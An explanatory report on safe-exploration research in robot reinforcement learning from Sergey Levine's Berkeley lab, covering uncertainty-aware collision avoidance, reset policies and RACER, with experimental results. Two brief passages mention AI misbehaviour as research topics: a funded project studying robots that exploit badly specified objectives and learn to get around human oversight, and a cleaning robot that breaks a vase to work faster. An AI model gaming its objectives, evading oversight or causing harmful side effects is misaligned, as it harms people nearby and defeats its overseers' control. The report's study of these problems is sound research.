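# Safe exploration and uncertainty-aware control in Sergey Levine's Berkeley lab

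## What safe exploration means and where this work comes from

Safe exploration is the problem of limiting the harm a learning agent does while it is still learning. It matters most for robots, because some of the mistakes they make while learning by trial and error damage the robot or whatever is near it. Sergey Levine, of the Robotic AI and Learning Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, co-authored three papers on the problem, released as preprints between 2017 and 2020. The papers propose different ways to limit damage during training, and they start from different ideas of what "safe" means.

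### Reinforcement learning with a small car

All three papers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from a reward signal instead of worked examples. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car to drive fast without hitting the walls. The car had a webcam and switches at the front that registered crashes.

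The state is everything true of the car and its surroundings at one moment: where the car is, how fast it is going, where the walls are. The software rarely has access to all of that. It gets an observation, in this case a grey camera image 32 pixels wide and 18 high. Every half second it picks an action, which for the car means a speed and a steering angle. The policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. After each step comes a reward, a number that is high when the car drives at the target speed and low when it hits something. (Kahn and colleagues write this as a cost to minimise, which amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed.)

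An episode is one attempt. The car starts from a set position and drives until it crashes or reaches a fixed number of steps. Somebody then carries it back to the start. This is a hard reset, which is an outside intervention, usually by a person, that returns the robot or its surroundings to a starting state. Hard resets take no effort in a simulator, but in a laboratory they can take up a researcher's afternoon.

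The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The rest of the subject relies on one piece of mathematics, the Q-function. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines Q(s, a) as the total reward to expect if the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and follows its policy from then on.

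Suppose the car earns 1 for every step without a crash, a crash ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. There is a wall half a second ahead. Driving straight on earns nothing, so its Q-value is 0. Turning left earns 1 now and, if the policy avoids every wall afterwards, 0.9 on the next step, 0.81 on the one after, and so on without end, which adds up to 10. Nobody gives the car these numbers. A neural network estimates them from recorded driving, using the fact that the value of an action must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

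Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), averaged over the next states s′ and actions a′ that may follow.

Training adjusts the network until the two sides roughly match on the recorded steps. Researchers often call a network of this kind a critic.

A critic can also estimate future failures instead of rewards. If a crash scores 1 and everything else scores 0, with no discount, and the episode ends at the first crash, then the expected total is the probability that the car crashes during the episode.

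### Why the car has to crash

A car that only repeats what has worked so far will never find a faster path around an obstacle. It has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best on current information but that yield new information. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 survey of research problems, explains that this is dangerous because the agent does not understand the consequences of those actions well. A common method is to pick an action at random every so often, without considering what damage it might do. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost life, but the survey gives the example of a robot helicopter that flies into the ground. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the broader point that every action an agent takes is exploratory as long as it is uncertain how the world will respond, even if nobody intended the action as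 an experiment.

The difficulty is sharper for the car, and Kahn and colleagues call it a quandary. The car must experience collisions to learn how to avoid them, but a collision at speed may wreck it.

The ways around this all depend on knowing something in advance. Engineers can hard-code an override, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it is too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Engineers can also train in simulation, where reinforcement learning has had most of its successes. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect simulation to stop being enough for very complex systems and for systems that deal with people, because good simulators will be too hard to build. A more recent option is to start from a policy that performs poorly but is already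 safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain one from old data or a simulator, and their agent falls back on it whenever its own choice could break the safety limit under a pessimistic forecast.

None of the three Levine papers requires a safe policy at the outset, but this means some failures have to happen. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, concede that their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or one like it, and needed a manual reset. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, likewise write that zero failures is impossible for an agent that learns about failure only by failing. So "safe" in this work means fewer or milder failures.

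### Safe while learning and safe afterwards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising the harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Suppose two cars both learn to drive a hundred laps without touching a wall, but one crashed 400 times while learning and the other 20 times. Testing the finished policies would not reveal this difference, which is what safe exploration is concerned with. The paper uses self-driving cars as its example. Companies fine-tune their driving software on data from cars already on the road, so the learning process takes place in traffic.

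The distinction affects what researchers should measure. Ray and colleagues recommend separately measuring how well the final policy does its task, how well it respects the safety limits, and the average safety cost over the whole of training. A method can do well on the first two and terribly on the third. Bharadhwaj and colleagues criticize some earlier work for this, saying it produced safe policies only once training had converged. Wendl and colleagues state that poor performance during learning is tolerable, but safety has to hold in every episode.

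### Putting a limit on failure

A designer who tries to make a car careful by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each crash has no way of working out the right penalty before training starts. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments for safe exploration, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, the car will drive recklessly because doing so is profitable. If the fine is too heavy, the car may never learn to drive at all.

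Constrained reinforcement learning turns this around. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it. In symbols, with π for the policy:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R is the expected reward, C is the expected safety cost and d is the limit. If the cost is 1 for a failed episode and 0 otherwise, C is the probability of failure, and a limit of 0.03 allows three failures in a hundred episodes on average. To turn this into a statement about safe exploration, the limit must hold for every policy the agent tries along the way, and not only for the last one.

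Ray and colleagues proposed this as the standard formalism for the field, and they address the main objection to it, which is that somebody still has to define the cost. A badly defined cost gives an unsafe agent, so the constraint may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour somewhere else. They answer that people can teach a machine a cost function just as they can teach it a reward function. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not hit a human" carries over from one task to another, while a reward for assembling widgets does not. The objection still matters for a robot, because a limit on the failure rate protects only against the events that somebody thought to label as failures.

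### Uncertainty that comes from lack of data

If a car could detect which situations were unfamiliar, it could drive cautiously only in those. This requires separating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world or in the measurement. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with ruler measurements of a table, which keep differing slightly however many are taken. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on very few photographs of cats, whose predictions about cats are uncertain until it gets more photographs. For the car, a patch of dust that sometimes makes the wheels slip creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a glass door creates epistemic uncertainty if the car has only ever driven between brick walls.

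Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same problem. Kahn and colleagues train each network on a different random resample of the recorded data, while Eysenbach and colleagues start each one from different random weights. The networks' predictions should agree where there is plenty of data and can differ where there is little. Suppose ten networks estimate the chance of a crash. If all ten put it at 50%, they agree that a crash is as likely as not. If five put it at 0% and five at 100%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement indicates that the data are not enough to determine the answer. *JUCAL* (2026) treats the spread between members' predictions as epistemic uncertainty and the uncertainty within each member's prediction as aleatoric.

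Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that "shrinks with more data" fails as a definition of epistemic uncertainty unless it specifies which data. In Young's counterexample, all the training data come from one place, and a hidden coin flip determines the answer in another. No amount of data from the first place gives any information about that answer, but a single observation in the second place settles it. Similarly, a car could drive between brick walls for a year and learn nothing about glass doors. Encountering a glass door would settle the question, but that encounter may be the crash the car was supposed to avoid.

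Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble can depend more on how the networks were trained than on gaps in what they have learned. Under some training conditions, disagreement falls to zero while the real uncertainty does not change. Under others, it mostly reflects the scale of the random starting weights. Ensemble disagreement may still be useful to a robot, but experiments are needed to check whether it rises in dangerous places.

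### Three ideas of what counts as safe

Kahn and colleagues have the robot slow down when its collision predictions are uncertain, and they count a gentle impact as safe. Eysenbach and colleagues define safe as reversible, so they let the robot go only where a second learned policy is predicted to be able to bring it back. Bharadhwaj and colleagues define safe as keeping the probability of failure low, and they block actions that a critic trained to overestimate risk rates as dangerous.

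The same event can be safe under one of these views and unsafe under another. Suppose the car rolls into a cardboard box at walking pace. On the gentle-impact view, nothing bad has happened, and the car has gained a useful data point. On the reversibility view, safety depends on whether the car can back out again. On the low-probability view, it depends on what the designer labelled as failure. If any contact counts, the nudge is as much a failure as a crash at full speed, because the signal is either 0 or 1.

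*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned two of these ideas, reversible actions and a small probability of very bad outcomes, as possible definitions of safety before Levine's co-authors used them. Ray and colleagues think reversibility is a decent rule of thumb in some robotics problems but a poor general definition, because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

Wendl and colleagues distinguish methods that have safety proofs but struggle with large problems from methods that scale but offer weaker assurances. They put both the reset paper and the critic paper in the scalable group, and note that theoretical guarantees vary within it.

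### Whose work it is

Levine is the only author the three papers share, and only the collision paper's authors were all at Berkeley. One of the five, Pieter Abbeel, was also at OpenAI. The reset paper came largely out of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, where Benjamin Eysenbach worked on it as a member of the residency programme. Levine listed both Google and Berkeley as affiliations. Homanga Bharadhwaj, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, led the critic paper from Toronto during a virtual visit to Levine's lab, with three co-authors at Berkeley, including Levine, and two in Toronto.

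In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to the university, totaling $1,450,016, for a four-year AI safety research project, according to its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. The project was to be led by Levine and Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who studies how robots and people interact. Each was to spend about a fifth of their time on it, with help from four graduate students.

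In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, the proposal for the project, Levine and Dragan planned to study mainly how real robots misread or exploit badly specified objectives and whether they learn to get around human oversight, rather than crashes in training. The proposal lists uncertainty estimation among the possible mitigations to study and cites the collision paper, then under review, as Levine's earlier work on the subject.

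None of the three papers mentions these gifts in its acknowledgements. Kahn and co-authors, whose preprint appeared eight months before the award, credit the Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation and the Berkeley Deep Drive consortium. Bharadhwaj and co-authors thank the Vector Institute and the University of Toronto for computing support. Eysenbach and co-authors thank only individual colleagues.

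## Position one: slow down when the prediction is uncertain

Kahn and colleagues propose that a robot's unavoidable collisions should happen at low speed. Before each movement, the robot estimates how likely a collision is and adds a margin based on how uncertain that estimate is. The higher the total, the more heavily the robot penalizes speed. It can then drive fast in places that resemble its past experience and slowly everywhere else, and it learns from the low-speed collisions.

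### From a camera image to a speed

The collision predictor is a neural network with two layers of 40 units. It takes the current camera image and a sequence of actions the robot might take over the next one to two seconds, and it outputs a single number f, the collision score. The logistic function, L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), turns this score into a collision probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a large negative score becomes nearly 0, and a large positive score becomes nearly 1. The training examples are short windows cut from the robot's own recordings, each labeled 1 if a collision happened in it and 0 otherwise.

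A single network gives one score and doesn't show how reliable that score is, so Kahn and colleagues use two techniques to get a spread of scores. The first is bootstrapping, which trains each network on its own random resample of the recordings. Each resample is as large as the original set, but some recordings are repeated and others are missing. Because a robot has to decide in real time, it can run only a few networks, which give a rough estimate of the uncertainty.

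The second technique, dropout, adds variety with little extra computation by switching off randomly chosen units inside a network. Engineers normally do this only during training, to stop the network from memorising its data. Kahn and colleagues also use dropout during prediction, so that repeated passes through the same network produce different scores. Dropout alone underestimates uncertainty, and they combine it with bootstrapping.

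The mean and standard deviation of all these scores give a cautious collision probability:

p = L(mean of f + λ_STD × standard deviation of f)

The designer chooses λ_STD, which sets how much the robot fears its own ignorance. At 0 it ignores the spread altogether.

Adding the spread before the logistic function can give a very different result from adding it after, because the function flattens out at both ends. Suppose two networks give scores of −10 and −4. They disagree a great deal, with a mean of −7 and a standard deviation of 3. As probabilities, the scores are 0.00005 and 0.018, and the disagreement nearly disappears. With λ_STD at 2, adding the spread after the logistic function gives a cautious probability of about 0.03, while adding it before gives L(−7 + 6), or about 0.27.

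The cautious probability then multiplies a penalty that grows with the square of the speed:

cost = task cost + p × λ_COLL × speed²

Here the task cost measures how far the robot is from what it should be doing, such as flying at a target speed, and λ_COLL sets how much collisions matter in comparison. Take a mean score of −3 and a λ_STD of 1. If the networks agree perfectly, p is 0.047. If their standard deviation is 2, p is 0.269. Now let the target speed be 1.6 metres per second, the task cost the squared difference from that target, and the collision weight 10. With p held fixed, the cheapest speed is 1.6/(1 + 10p). That is about 1.09 metres per second when the networks agree and 0.43 when they do not. The average prediction is the same in both cases, so the whole slowdown comes from the disagreement. (On the robot p is not fixed, because the network scores every action sequence separately.)

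A planner compares the costs of a fixed set of action sequences, 190 for the quadrotor and 49 for the car. It carries out the first action of the lowest-cost sequence, then plans again from a new camera image. After a batch of attempts, the networks retrain on everything recorded so far. When the networks disagree, slower action sequences have lower costs, so the vehicle slows down without a separate emergency routine.

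### What happened in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a cylindrical obstacle, using only a 16-by-16-pixel image. Each experiment used 50 bootstrapped networks and ran five times with different random seeds. With λ_STD at 0, the quadrotor learned to fly at nearly the target speed but had high-speed collisions while learning. Raising λ_STD lowered the crash speeds. Raising it too far also lowered the final performance, and at large values the quadrotor never reached the target.

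Any penalty on speed could make crashes gentler, so Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimate mattered by replacing the spread in the formula with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make the quadrotor safer and made it worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but also much worse at its task, since adding 100 to any ordinary score makes a collision look certain everywhere. The measured spread gave a better balance of safety and performance, so it must have carried some information about where the danger was. Raising the collision weight λ_COLL without accounting for uncertainty did not help either, probably because the weight multiplies a number close to zero where the network wrongly predicts no collision.

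The real quadrotor, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. It could run only five bootstrapped networks. Each of the five runs began with the same six demonstrations by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. With λ_STD at 2, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions than with λ_STD at 0, especially at higher speeds, but its final performance fell short of the target. The pilot stepped in whenever a crash looked imminent, and the software counted each intervention as a collision, so the collision figures depend partly on the pilot's judgement.

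In the car experiment, Kahn and colleagues allowed collisions at full speed. The car started without demonstrations and drove for about 15 minutes per run. Accounting for uncertainty led to 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, at a comparable final speed. By the end, almost 70% of attempts finished without a collision, with or without the uncertainty term. This is the weakest of the three results because it comes from two runs per setting, and a 13% difference could easily be luck.

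### What the method takes for granted

The approach works only if slow collisions are harmless. That assumption is reasonable for a toy car with a bumper, but less so for a robot carrying something fragile or working near a staircase, because a slow mistake can then be as bad as a fast one. The planner also needs at least a rough model of how the vehicle responds to commands, but it has no advance information about where the obstacles are.

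Kahn and colleagues worry most about the quality of the uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are too low, the robot may crash at speed. If they are too high, the robot will be "perpetually scared" and never learn to do its job well, which they suggest as one explanation for the real quadrotor's disappointing final speed. Their other explanation is that the robot always does what the planner rates best and never looks for better strategies, so it can get stuck with a poor one. They recommend combining caution with more optimistic exploration.

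*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is a version of that combination. The algorithm keeps a set of world models consistent with the data and allows a policy only if its expected safety cost stays within the limit under the worst of these models. Among the allowed policies, it first picks those that lead to situations where the models are most uncertain, because it learns the most there.

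As and colleagues prove that this keeps every episode within the limit with high probability. The proof requires well-calibrated uncertainty estimates and at least one policy that is known to be safe at the start. The version for camera images doesn't fully meet either condition. It uses an ensemble of neural networks to estimate uncertainty, and it begins by collecting data for 200,000 steps without penalizing safety violations. After this warm-up, it violated the limits much less than the comparison methods did, though all the tests were in simulation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, builds uncertainty about the gap between simulator and reality into the safety limits and tests the result on two real robots.

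### RACER: judging actions by their worst outcomes

Levine returned to the problem with Kyle Stachowicz, also at Berkeley, in *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024). They trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive off-road as fast as possible without crashing or rolling over. Their method needs no model of the vehicle because a critic learns the value of actions directly from experience.

RACER's critic estimates a probability distribution over total reward, not just the average, so its estimates can show rare disasters. The critic is an ensemble of networks, and RACER pools their estimates into one distribution. The policy then maximises the average over the worst part of that distribution, called the conditional value at risk. Suppose ten networks assess a fast turn. Nine predict a total reward of 10, and the tenth predicts a rollover and a total reward of 0. A standard method would take the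 turn because the pooled average is 9, but RACER would avoid it because the average of the worst tenth is 0. Stachowicz and Levine show a similar case from their simulator, in which only one member of the ensemble predicted a rollover.

Besides using disagreement to mark unfamiliar actions, the method adds a second term to the training objective that pushes the critic to give spread-out predictions for actions beyond those the car may currently take. The car starts with a low speed limit, and the software raises it only while the critic's worst-case estimate for driving near the limit remains good. This is another form of Kahn and colleagues' principle, but here the limit applies to all situations at once.

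On a real outdoor course, the car failed twice while training with RACER and four times with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Two of the failures with soft actor-critic happened above 2 metres per second, while none of RACER's did. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second compared with 2.92. A difference of two failures is weak evidence, so most of the support comes from simulation, where each method trained for 250,000 steps and the results are averages over five runs. The simulated tasks were driving on flat ground, driving on bumpy ground, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run without toppling over.

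| Method | Flat: failures | Flat: speed (m/s) | Bumpy: failures | Bumpy: speed (m/s) | Cheetah: failures | Cheetah: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 | 11 | 9.61 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 | 23 | 9.49 |
| RACER without adaptive speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 | 26 | 9.35 |
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 | 152 | 7.67 |
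| Soft actor-critic with a failure limit | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 | 80 | 7.45 |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 | 63 | 5.12 |
| WCSAC (worst-case method with bell-curve returns) | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 | 14 | 0.03 |
| MPPI (planner with a learned model) | 1,000 | 4.21 | 2,570 | 3.60 | 1 | 9.61 |
| PPO (standard method that needs much more data) | 2,750 | 2.55 | 16,000 | 1.79 | – | – |

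On flat ground, RACER failed 69 times and the standard algorithm failed 287 times. RACER without epistemic uncertainty failed 122 times, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the focus on bad outcomes and the rising speed limit. Accounting for the critic's epistemic uncertainty prevented another 53 failures, over 40% of those that remained.

Two of the comparisons need care. The safety critic, which rejects actions it rates as too likely to end in failure, learned from scratch during the same training run. Its inventors recommend training it first on unfiltered, unsafe actions, and Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that the lack of such data may have hurt its performance. The planner's driving figures are extrapolations from a tenth of the training time, and the planner had fewer failures than RACER on the cheetah task.

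Caution did not make RACER slower overall, though it did slow the quadrotor in Kahn and colleagues' experiments. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that frequent crashes distort the critic's estimates, so a car that crashes less also learns better. Too much caution still hurt performance, which dropped sharply when they based the policy on only the worst 5% of outcomes or less.

RACER needs an initial set of safe actions, such as driving slowly or doing nothing. Stachowicz and Levine also state that it does not provide the true "safety constraint" that a full-size self-driving car would need. It reduces failures enough to get a good final policy, but 69 rollovers would be unacceptable on a public road.

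### Does disagreement reveal the unfamiliar?

Both methods assume that the networks disagree in situations unlike those in their training data. Kahn and colleagues expected bootstrapping to be more reliable here than a single network trained to recognise danger, which may classify a completely new scene as safe. A year later, McAllister, Kahn, Levine and colleagues (2018) were less confident. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, they point out that an ensemble can handle new images of the kind it was trained on, but may give overconfident or unpredictable answers for images of a different kind. For example, an ensemble trained on city streets may be unreliable on a country road, however many networks it contains.

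Their remedy uses a second network that redraws an unfamiliar image as several familiar-looking ones. If the collision predictor gives similar answers for all the redrawn images, the unfamiliar feature, such as a different wall colour, probably doesn't matter. If the answers vary, the system should be cautious. They tested this on recordings from a small car that had learned in one building and then drove in another. The software could call for human help, and they assumed that help always prevented the crash.

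When the car drove itself 90% of the time, a bootstrapped ensemble averted 65.2% of crashes and a single network averted 50.7%. Adding the redrawing step to the ensemble did not help at this level (64.0%), though it helped slightly when the car drove itself less often. An alarm based only on image novelty averted 7.6%. Disagreement within the ensemble was therefore useful in an unfamiliar building, but about a third of the crashes still happened.

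Ensembles have kept their good reputation since then. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls them the de facto gold standard, although it notes that their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. There are exceptions, and one illustrates Young's warning that disagreement may not track real uncertainty. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks that process graph data made nearly the same predictions, even when the data shifted and their errors grew. A robot relying on such an ensemble would not slow down when its predictions were wrong. The study did not involve robots, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is in control.

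Recent tests on robots are moderately encouraging. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measured how much two copies of a large robot policy disagreed about the next movement. On a real arm, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background, this disagreement predicted failures with a balanced accuracy of 73%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. Four copies reached 78%, but each decision took about two and a half times as long as with the policy alone. The need for fast decisions also limited Kahn and colleagues to five networks on their real robots.

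Results can also vary greatly from one set of tasks to another. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) avoids training an ensemble by making small random changes to the weights of a single policy and comparing the altered copies. Lee and Har report that, with objects moved around in one set of simulated tasks, a failed attempt had a 96% probability of getting a higher uncertainty score than a successful one. In another set, also with objects moved around, the probability was 64%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

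Even a good uncertainty signal needs a threshold, and a poorly chosen one can make the robot too cautious. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) used an ensemble to detect when a robot's learned world model was making predictions outside its training data. In a simple driving simulation with no failures in the training data, the resulting filter distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with 94% balanced accuracy. Shifting the threshold in one direction reduced that to 71%.

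Their second task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, the simulated arm failed in 41% of attempts. With a filter based on epistemic uncertainty, it failed in 20% and ran out of time in 8%. A cruder measure that also included randomness in the environment reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues add that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, so an ensemble's uncertainty can be low when its prediction is wrong.

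Unfamiliar scenes are not necessarily dangerous, either. *EqC* (2026), which concerns robots that keep learning after deployment, reports that a capable policy often copes with a strange scene, while many failures occur in ordinary ones because an object slips or small errors add up. Novelty alarms therefore cause needless human takeovers. Römer and colleagues found the same problem with two novelty detectors, which raised no alarm in only 58% and 54% of successful attempts, compared with 81% for a detector based on disagreement between policies.

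False alarms matter less if the robot's only response is to slow down. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, built this response into an autonomous racing car, using a different kind of uncertainty-aware network. The car slows down when its estimate of how sharply the track ahead bends is uncertain, and stays slow until the estimate becomes more certain. A false alarm adds a little lap time but doesn't require a person's attention, as a takeover would. Missed alarms are just as serious as before, because the car then enters the unfamiliar bend at full speed.

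## Position two: go only where the robot can return from

Slowing down limits only the damage that depends on speed. Even a gentle push can send a puck off the far side of the table, where the robot arm can't reach it, and training then stops until somebody fetches it. To keep the robot out of situations it cannot undo, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy to put everything back.

### How an early abort works

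The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. Both policies choose from the same actions and can learn from each other's experience, but they have different rewards. In the puck task, the forward policy's reward depends mainly on how close the puck is to the goal, while the reset policy's reward depends mainly on how close the puck is to its starting position. For a running robot, the reset reward is high when it stands upright near its starting point.

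The reset policy has its own Q-function, Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how well a reset would go if the robot took action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and everything else earns 0, this is the probability of getting back. Before the robot carries out any action that the forward policy proposes, the software checks that

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min,

where the designer chooses the threshold Q_min. If the action fails the check, the robot does not take it and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort. At the start of training the reset policy can recover from very few places, so the robot stays close to where it began. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check and the robot can go further.

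Some resets still fail. The software cannot determine whether a better policy could have recovered, so as a rule of thumb it requests a hard reset after the reset policy has failed N times in a row. A small N wastes a person's time on states the robot could have escaped by itself, while a large N leaves the robot stuck in states it cannot escape, where it learns nothing.

Q_reset is least reliable in states the robot has never visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble of Q-functions and compare three rules for when to abort. Suppose three Q-functions' estimates for an action are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and the threshold, Q_min, is 0.4. The optimistic rule aborts only if every estimate is below the threshold, so the robot goes ahead. The realist rule aborts if the mean is below the threshold. Here the mean is 0.47, so the robot also goes ahead. The pessimistic rule aborts if any estimate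 is below the threshold, so the robot stops because of the 0.2.

### What happened in simulation

All of the experiments were simulated. The simplest used a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves from square to square. Some squares were traps that the agent could leave only through a hard reset. Raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78%, with little or no increase in the steps needed to solve the task. Another board had two goals, one of which was a trap. Nothing made the forward policy favor either goal, but early aborts kept the agent away from the trap.

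Practising the reset matters even in tasks where nothing can go wrong, such as swinging a ball on a string into a cup. Without resets, an ordinary policy that catches the ball once can earn the maximum reward by keeping it in the cup, so it never practises the catch again and fails when the ball starts below the cup. A reset policy lowers the ball after every attempt, and with one, the agent learned the task without any hard resets.

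In the puck task, Leave No Trace learned somewhat more slowly than the standard method, which resets after every episode, but it reached the same reward with half the hard resets. In another task, where a simulated two-legged "cheetah" ran along a cliff, Leave No Trace needed about a tenth of the hard resets and ended with a substantially higher reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that early aborts kept the agent from wasting time at the bottom of the cliff. A fall did not end the episode in their set-up, so the reward advantage may be smaller against a standard method that stops at the fall.

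They also varied the settings one at a time:

- **Threshold.** In these tasks Q_reset runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. Raising Q_min to 80 in the puck task gave nearly the same reward with 33% fewer hard resets.
- **Reset attempts.** In the puck task, going from one attempt to four reduced hard resets by a further factor of 2.5 and cost less than 25% of the reward. On the cliff, more attempts brought hard resets close to zero at no cost in reward.
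- **Ensemble size.** A single network failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets. Larger ensembles learned it, and adding networks slightly reduced the number of hard resets.
- **Abort rule.** In the gridworld only the optimistic rule explored efficiently, and the other two failed at high thresholds. In the continuous tasks the choice made little difference.

The last result suggests that the ensemble helps mainly by making estimates less biased in new states, and that pessimism adds little. The evidence for all these effects is limited, though, because each setting ran with only five random seeds and the figures are medians over the seeds that solved the task. Leaving out the failed seeds makes any setting that sometimes fails look better than it is.

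The method can also make a hard task learnable. In a peg-insertion task, the forward policy took the peg out of the hole and the reset policy put it back in. At first, early aborts stopped the forward policy when the peg had barely left the hole, so the reset policy began with very short insertions. As it improved, the aborts came later and the insertions got longer. An agent that practised only insertion, always starting outside the hole, never learned the task.

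### What the method takes for granted

The designer has to supply a reward for resetting, and the software has to recognise a successful reset. In a simulator, the software can read the positions of the robot and the puck directly, but on a real robot it has to infer them from noisy sensors.

At least one way of completing the task must also be reversible. If both goals in the gridworld had been traps, the early aborts that protected the agent would have kept it from finishing the task.

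The method treats every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest assigning a different penalty to each kind of reset but did not test this. As with the other two methods, the robot has to encounter a danger before it can learn to avoid it.

### Reversible is not the same as safe

The idea of defining safety by which states remain reachable is older than Leave No Trace. In 2012 Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel called an action safe if the agent could still reach every other state after taking it. Their method worked only for problems with a small number of states. Leave No Trace scales to larger problems partly because it requires only that the robot be able to return to a starting state, even if it can no longer reach some other states.

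Ray and colleagues' objection applies to both definitions, since each forbids good irreversible actions such as cutting or gluing. Engineers sometimes get around this by changing the task. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a real robot arm to push a memory card into a computer's motherboard. They counted an attempt as a success when the card was fully in but the slot's lock had not yet closed, so that the card was easy to remove for another try.

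The opposite error, allowing a dangerous action because the robot can reset afterward, is more worrying. A robot arm could swing past somebody's face and still return perfectly to its starting position. The check covers only what the reset reward measures, which for the cheetah was its distance from the start, whether it was standing, and how much effort it used. A real robot could do well on all three measures after scratching the floor or wearing out a motor.

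*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses harm of this kind as a side effect, with the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A reset reward would protect the vase if it included the vase's condition, since the robot cannot repair a broken vase, but not if it tracked only the robot's position. The designer still has to list what matters, as with a limit on labelled failures.

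### Learning without resets after 2018

Later researchers took up the idea mostly to save labour. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Sharma, Xu and colleagues, including Levine, built a benchmark of six simulated tasks with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Standard training resets roughly a thousand times as often. One of the methods they tested alternated between a forward and a backward policy, as Leave No Trace does.

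Its results were uneven. It scored 0.94 out of 1 at moving a mug around a table, compared with 0.80 for ordinary learning with frequent resets. Both scored 1.00 at closing a door. It scored 0 at inserting a peg, while ordinary learning scored 1.00. Training in the earlier peg experiment had begun with the peg already in the hole, which may explain the different result. None of the methods built for rare resets made real progress on the peg task or on a set of kitchen tasks.

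Sharma and colleagues suggest that frequent resets help by keeping the agent near the start and the goal, while an agent left alone drifts into unhelpful places. But drifting also made performance depend less on the starting position. When they started the mug task from random positions, performance fell by 14.3% for the forward-backward policy and by 37.4% for the policy trained with frequent resets.

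### People as the safety policy

Levine's later work on real robots has relied on people to stop bad attempts and set up new ones. In HIL-SERL, the system that learned to insert the memory card, an operator watches the robot train and can take control with a 3D mouse at any moment. The operator steps in when the robot is stuck or heading for a state it cannot recover from. The corrections go into the training data. Between attempts, either a scripted movement or a person resets the scene.

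The robots learned nearly all of the tasks in one to two and a half hours, reaching a 100% success rate. Operators intervened often at first and hardly at all by the end. Without the corrections, success fell to 48% on the memory card and to 0% on fitting a car dashboard, even with about ten times as many demonstrations. Luo and colleagues mainly measured success, speed and the share of time under human control, so it is hard to tell how many accidents the operators prevented. The assembled computer started up, so training had not ruined its parts.

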